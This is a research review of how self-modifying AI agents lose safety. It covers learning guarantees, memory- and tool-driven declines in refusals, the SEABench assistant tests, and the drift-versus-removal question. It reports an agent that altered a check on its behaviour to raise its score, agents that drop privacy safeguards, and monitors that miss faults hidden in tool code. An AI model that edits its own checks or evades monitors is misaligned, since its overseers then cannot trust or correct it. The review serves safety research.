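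A perfectly myopic agent is an exception. In the formula above, the next policy appears only in the term multiplied by γ. When γ = 0, that term disappears, so a realistic agent gains nothing by removing a limit. It also gains nothing by keeping one, so, like the ignorant agent, it might remove it by accident.

### Edits that put learning at risk

An agent that changes itself could also lose the ability to learn, including the ability to learn from correction. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, asked when the standard mathematical guarantee of learning still holds after self-modification. The guarantee applies to a family of models, such as all straight lines. With enough examples, a learner has a high probability of getting close to the best model in the family, and the same number of examples is enough whatever the source of the data.

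Whether a family has this guarantee depends on its capacity. For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that sorts numbers between −1 and 1 by the sign of a polynomial. A straight line changes sign at most once, so it can label two points in all four ways, but it can't label three points plus, minus, plus. A polynomial of degree *d* changes sign at most *d* times, so the family's capacity is *d* + 1.

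The learner may now raise the degree *d* by one whenever this increases its utility on the data it has. Each increase can look like progress because the larger family contains the smaller one. But a polynomial of degree 19 can fit any labels, even random ones, on 20 different points, so a perfect fit to 20 examples is no evidence about the next point. The guarantee holds if the designers cap the degree; otherwise, the capacity can grow without limit. Changing the training method at a fixed degree does not increase the capacity, because it affects how the learner searches the family, not what the family contains.

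Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee survives self-modification if and only if there is a bound on the capacity of the whole family of models the agent could reach under its own rule for accepting edits. Checking each stage separately isn't enough, because an agent could move through an endless series of single-model families, each with a capacity of zero, whose models together could fit any data.

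They also propose a *two-gate rule*, under which an agent may edit itself only if the edit passes two tests:

1. The error on separate validation data falls by at least 2ε + τ.
2. The new family lies inside a larger family that the designers fixed in advance, with a capacity suited to the amount of data.

ε is the most by which a measured error is likely to differ from the true one, for any model in the fixed family. It counts twice because the old and new measurements could both be off. τ is the improvement the designers demand on top. If ε and τ are both one percentage point, the measured error must fall by three points, and the true error then falls by at least one. An agent that starts with an error of 30%, in a family whose best model has an error of 10%, can therefore make at most 20 accepted edits.

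This rule guarantees learnability but not good values. One gate measures error on a task and the other measures capacity, so an agent that gets better at choosing fraud victims could pass both. An agent that loses the guarantee may still learn well, since Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often learn far better than worst-case theory predicts. Their theorems assume independent data from a fixed source, whereas an agent's actions affect what it sees next.

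The rule works only if the agent can't edit the gates. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent may be under pressure to weaken them, and that a guard for the gates would need its own guard, a regress they say they have not solved. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), the same researchers suggest putting the gates in hardware or a protected monitor, or giving an outside approver control of them. They argue that a limit on what an agent does now may not hold once the agent can change how it learns.

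An agent that learns from both task rewards and human corrections might gradually reduce the weight it gives to corrections. It would look as competent as before and still accept feedback, but the feedback would change it less and less. Wang and colleagues therefore want developers to apply a fixed set of corrections and measure how much the agent changes. When they tried this on a small artificial task, the benefit of a correction fell from 0.0050 to 0.0044 after a model had trained past a set budget. The reported uncertainties were 0.003 to 0.004, so the result illustrates the method but is very weak evidence for the effect.

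### Safety before and after self-improvement

Developers already build language-model agents that improve themselves from experience. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied how an agent's safety changes when it modifies its own weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps in which it calls a language model).

To study changes to weights, the researchers tested published models that had trained themselves on tasks the models invented, such as coding problems. Every model gave safe responses less often after this training, although the data it generated contained nothing explicitly harmful. When the researchers repeated the training for 200 steps and tested the models every ten steps, safety declined gradually. An agent trained to operate a computer lost its habit of refusing harmful instructions and avoiding phishing sites. Later safety training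 raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training.

To test memory, the researchers had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of software problems and write down strategies that had helped. They then asked it for malicious code, with and without these notes in its context. To test workflow, they ran an automatic search for 20 rounds to find the arrangement of calls to Qwen2.5-72B that solved the most coding problems. The repairs in the last column were single instructions, one to treat memories as references rather than rules, and the other to pay attention to safety when combining answers.

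| What changed | Requests refused before | After | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The fall in refusals overstates the harm from memory. With memory, the agent produced working malicious code for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%, and in about a quarter of cases it apparently neither refused nor succeeded. In the workflow experiment, the success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, and the repair lowered it only to 77.5%.

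The workflow result may have a simple cause. The search settled on a design that makes three separate attempts and then chooses the best. Shao and colleagues found that this last step tended to choose the more detailed answer, even if it was more harmful. If each attempt refuses 36.3% of the time and the last step picks a refusal only when all three attempts refuse, the whole system refuses 0.363³, or 4.8%, of requests. That is close to the observed 5.6%, although three attempts by the same model are unlikely to be fully independent. On this explanation, the model is as likely as before to refuse on each attempt, but the new structure gives it three chances to comply.

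An agent could also learn bad shortcuts from its memories. In one simulation, a customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to hand out refunds freely. In 40 other cases, the researchers wrote the memories so that an action that had usually earned good feedback was wrong for the new request. One medical agent told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Models that made no unsafe choices without memories made unsafe choices in 71.8% of cases on average with memories, and in 51.4% when told to treat the memories only as references. Because the researchers designed the memories to mislead, these figures measure how susceptible models are to misleading memories, not how often they would make unsafe choices in ordinary use.

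In the tool tests, eight models each wrote a tool for one task and then could reuse it on a riskier one. For example, a tool that unpacks archives is dangerous when given an archive designed to write files outside the chosen folder. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, either because the tool had a flaw or because the agent used a sound tool carelessly. Unlike the earlier results, these include no comparison with agents that build no tools, so they don't show that toolmaking made the agents less safe.

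Shao and colleagues also asked six models to turn software projects containing hidden malicious code into tools. The most cautious model refused only 7.3% of the time. Telling it to assess safety first raised its refusal rate to 69.0%, so a large part of the problem was that the model hadn't checked.

### Memories of harmless tasks

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that collected memories only from harmless tasks, such as navigating websites or doing simulated household chores, so unsafe content in the memories could not explain any loss of safety. The weights of the seven models tested never changed. At each step, an agent retrieved the three most relevant memories and added them to its context.

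With a memory collected in advance, the agents carried out more harmful requests in all 21 comparisons, which covered seven models on three tests. The increases ranged from 1.8 to 14 percentage points. When the agents collected memories as they worked, the rate rose early and stayed high, even in runs of more than 800 steps.

Longer prompts can themselves make models perform worse, so Zhao and colleagues ran a control in which extra system instructions of the same length replaced the memories. These are the shares of harmful web tasks that the agents carried out:

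| Model | No memories | Memories of harmless tasks | Equally long instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length explains almost none of the increase. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to the fact that the memories all show the agent completing a task. Retrieving more of them at once made GPT-4o less safe. This fits the Bayesian account of in-context learning, with each memory serving as evidence against declining.

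Part of the increase has a less worrying explanation. The researchers read through cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and found that some memories had only helped the agent format its output correctly. In those cases, the agent had been safe before because it was incompetent. These cases made up 18% to 39% of the changes on the household test, depending on the model, and 0% to 17% on the web test. Ability probably also explains more than caution does about the household results before any memories were added, when the small Qwen3-8B carried out 15.6% of harmful requests and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 30.1%.

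Real agents will also receive harmful requests, so Zhao and colleagues added 50 of them to the tasks from which agents collected memories. Memories of carrying out these requests made GPT-4o even less safe. Memories of refusing them largely prevented the decline in safety, but GPT-4o then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it refused some of those too.

An agent that changes only its memory would be easy to restore, since deleting the memory gives back the original agent with its original level of skill. Removing what a model has learned by training its own weights is harder, unless the developer has kept an old copy.

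### An assistant that rewrites its own instructions

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a more realistic setting, a simulated personal assistant with access to one person's emails, calendar, finances and health records. An agent could rewrite its own instructions, its procedures for handling memory, or its tools. It first worked through tasks that rewarded efficiency and completeness. The researchers then switched off self-modification and gave both the agent and a copy that had never changed itself tasks that could be completed either safely or unsafely.

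The researchers used three recent models, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. The agents that had changed themselves completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged copies. They also behaved unsafely in 43.9% of 720 tests, while the unchanged copies never did. This safety difference is less dramatic than it looks, because the researchers had searched for tests on which the unchanged copy behaved safely and the changed one did not.

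A fairer comparison includes every version of a test that the search tried. Each kind of agent attempted 3,435 versions. The changed agents failed on safety in 1,105 (32.2%) and the unchanged agents in 833 (24.3%), so self-modification still made failures about a third more common. This figure may be somewhat high because the search favored tests that the changed agents would fail. Kimi K2.5 also judged all the work, including its own.

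Many failures came from rules that made sense in the task where the agent learned them but not in others. For example, an agent that had usefully combined details from several sources might make this a rule for every task, and then include private information in a message to the wrong person. Tools caused failures in 55.8% of the selected tests, compared with 38.8% for instructions and 37.1% for memory. In one case, an agent wrote a tool that removed private details only when asked to, although removal had previously been the default.

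Das and colleagues tested a monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning and blocks risky outputs. On Kimi K2.5, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs caused by changed instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those caused by tools. When an agent calls a faulty tool, its written reasoning can look harmless because the fault is in the tool's code.

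### Drift or deliberate removal

A safety limit can weaken through drift, as a side effect of unrelated changes, or an agent can deliberately remove it because it stands in the agent's way. The inference from Everitt and colleagues' model concerns deliberate removal, while the experiments on self-evolving agents mainly show drift.

The tasks the agents learned from are good evidence that refusals can fall without the agents having a motive to weaken their safety training, or even representing it as a limit. An agent that books a flight or fixes a software bug never has to refuse anything, so its disposition to refuse does not hinder the task and it has no instrumental reason to get rid of it. Yet refusals fell after such tasks in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, and after ordinary coding work in Shao and colleagues'.

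The SEABench results are less clear-cut because they show that self-modification contributed to the failures, but not why an agent made a particular edit. The earlier tasks rewarded speed and completeness, and steps such as asking for confirmation or removing private details get in the way of those goals, so an agent might have dropped a step for that reason.

A better-known case comes closer to removing a constraint. "Darwin Gödel Machine: Open-Ended Evolution of Self-Improving Agents" (2025) reports that one version of a coding agent that rewrites its own code raised its score by altering a check on its behaviour instead of fixing the behaviour. Even this doesn't require a motive, because the system keeps versions that score well. An edit that disables a check can therefore survive for the same reason that cooperation survived among the myopic learners in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

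Researchers could test more directly whether an agent loses safety rules through drift or because the rules slow it down. They could give the agent an instruction file with two safety rules that are equally easy to delete, only one of which slows its work. Drift should remove both at about the same rate. If the agent more often deletes the rule that slows it down, and the difference grows with the slowdown, then the slowdown is driving the edits. To tell whether this comes from the agent's own reasoning or from a process that keeps high-scoring edits, researchers would have to look at the edits the agent proposes before any are scored.

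Drift and deliberate removal of constraints call for different remedies. A developer can limit drift by repeating the safety tests after each round of changes and going back to an earlier version when the results get worse. This also helps against deliberate removal, but only while the agent cannot edit the tests or the stored versions and does not behave differently when it recognises a test. Developers had given all the agents in these studies access to change the parts that mattered. They can still keep a check in a separate program that the agent has no permission to alter, although it protects only against the harms it was written to catch.
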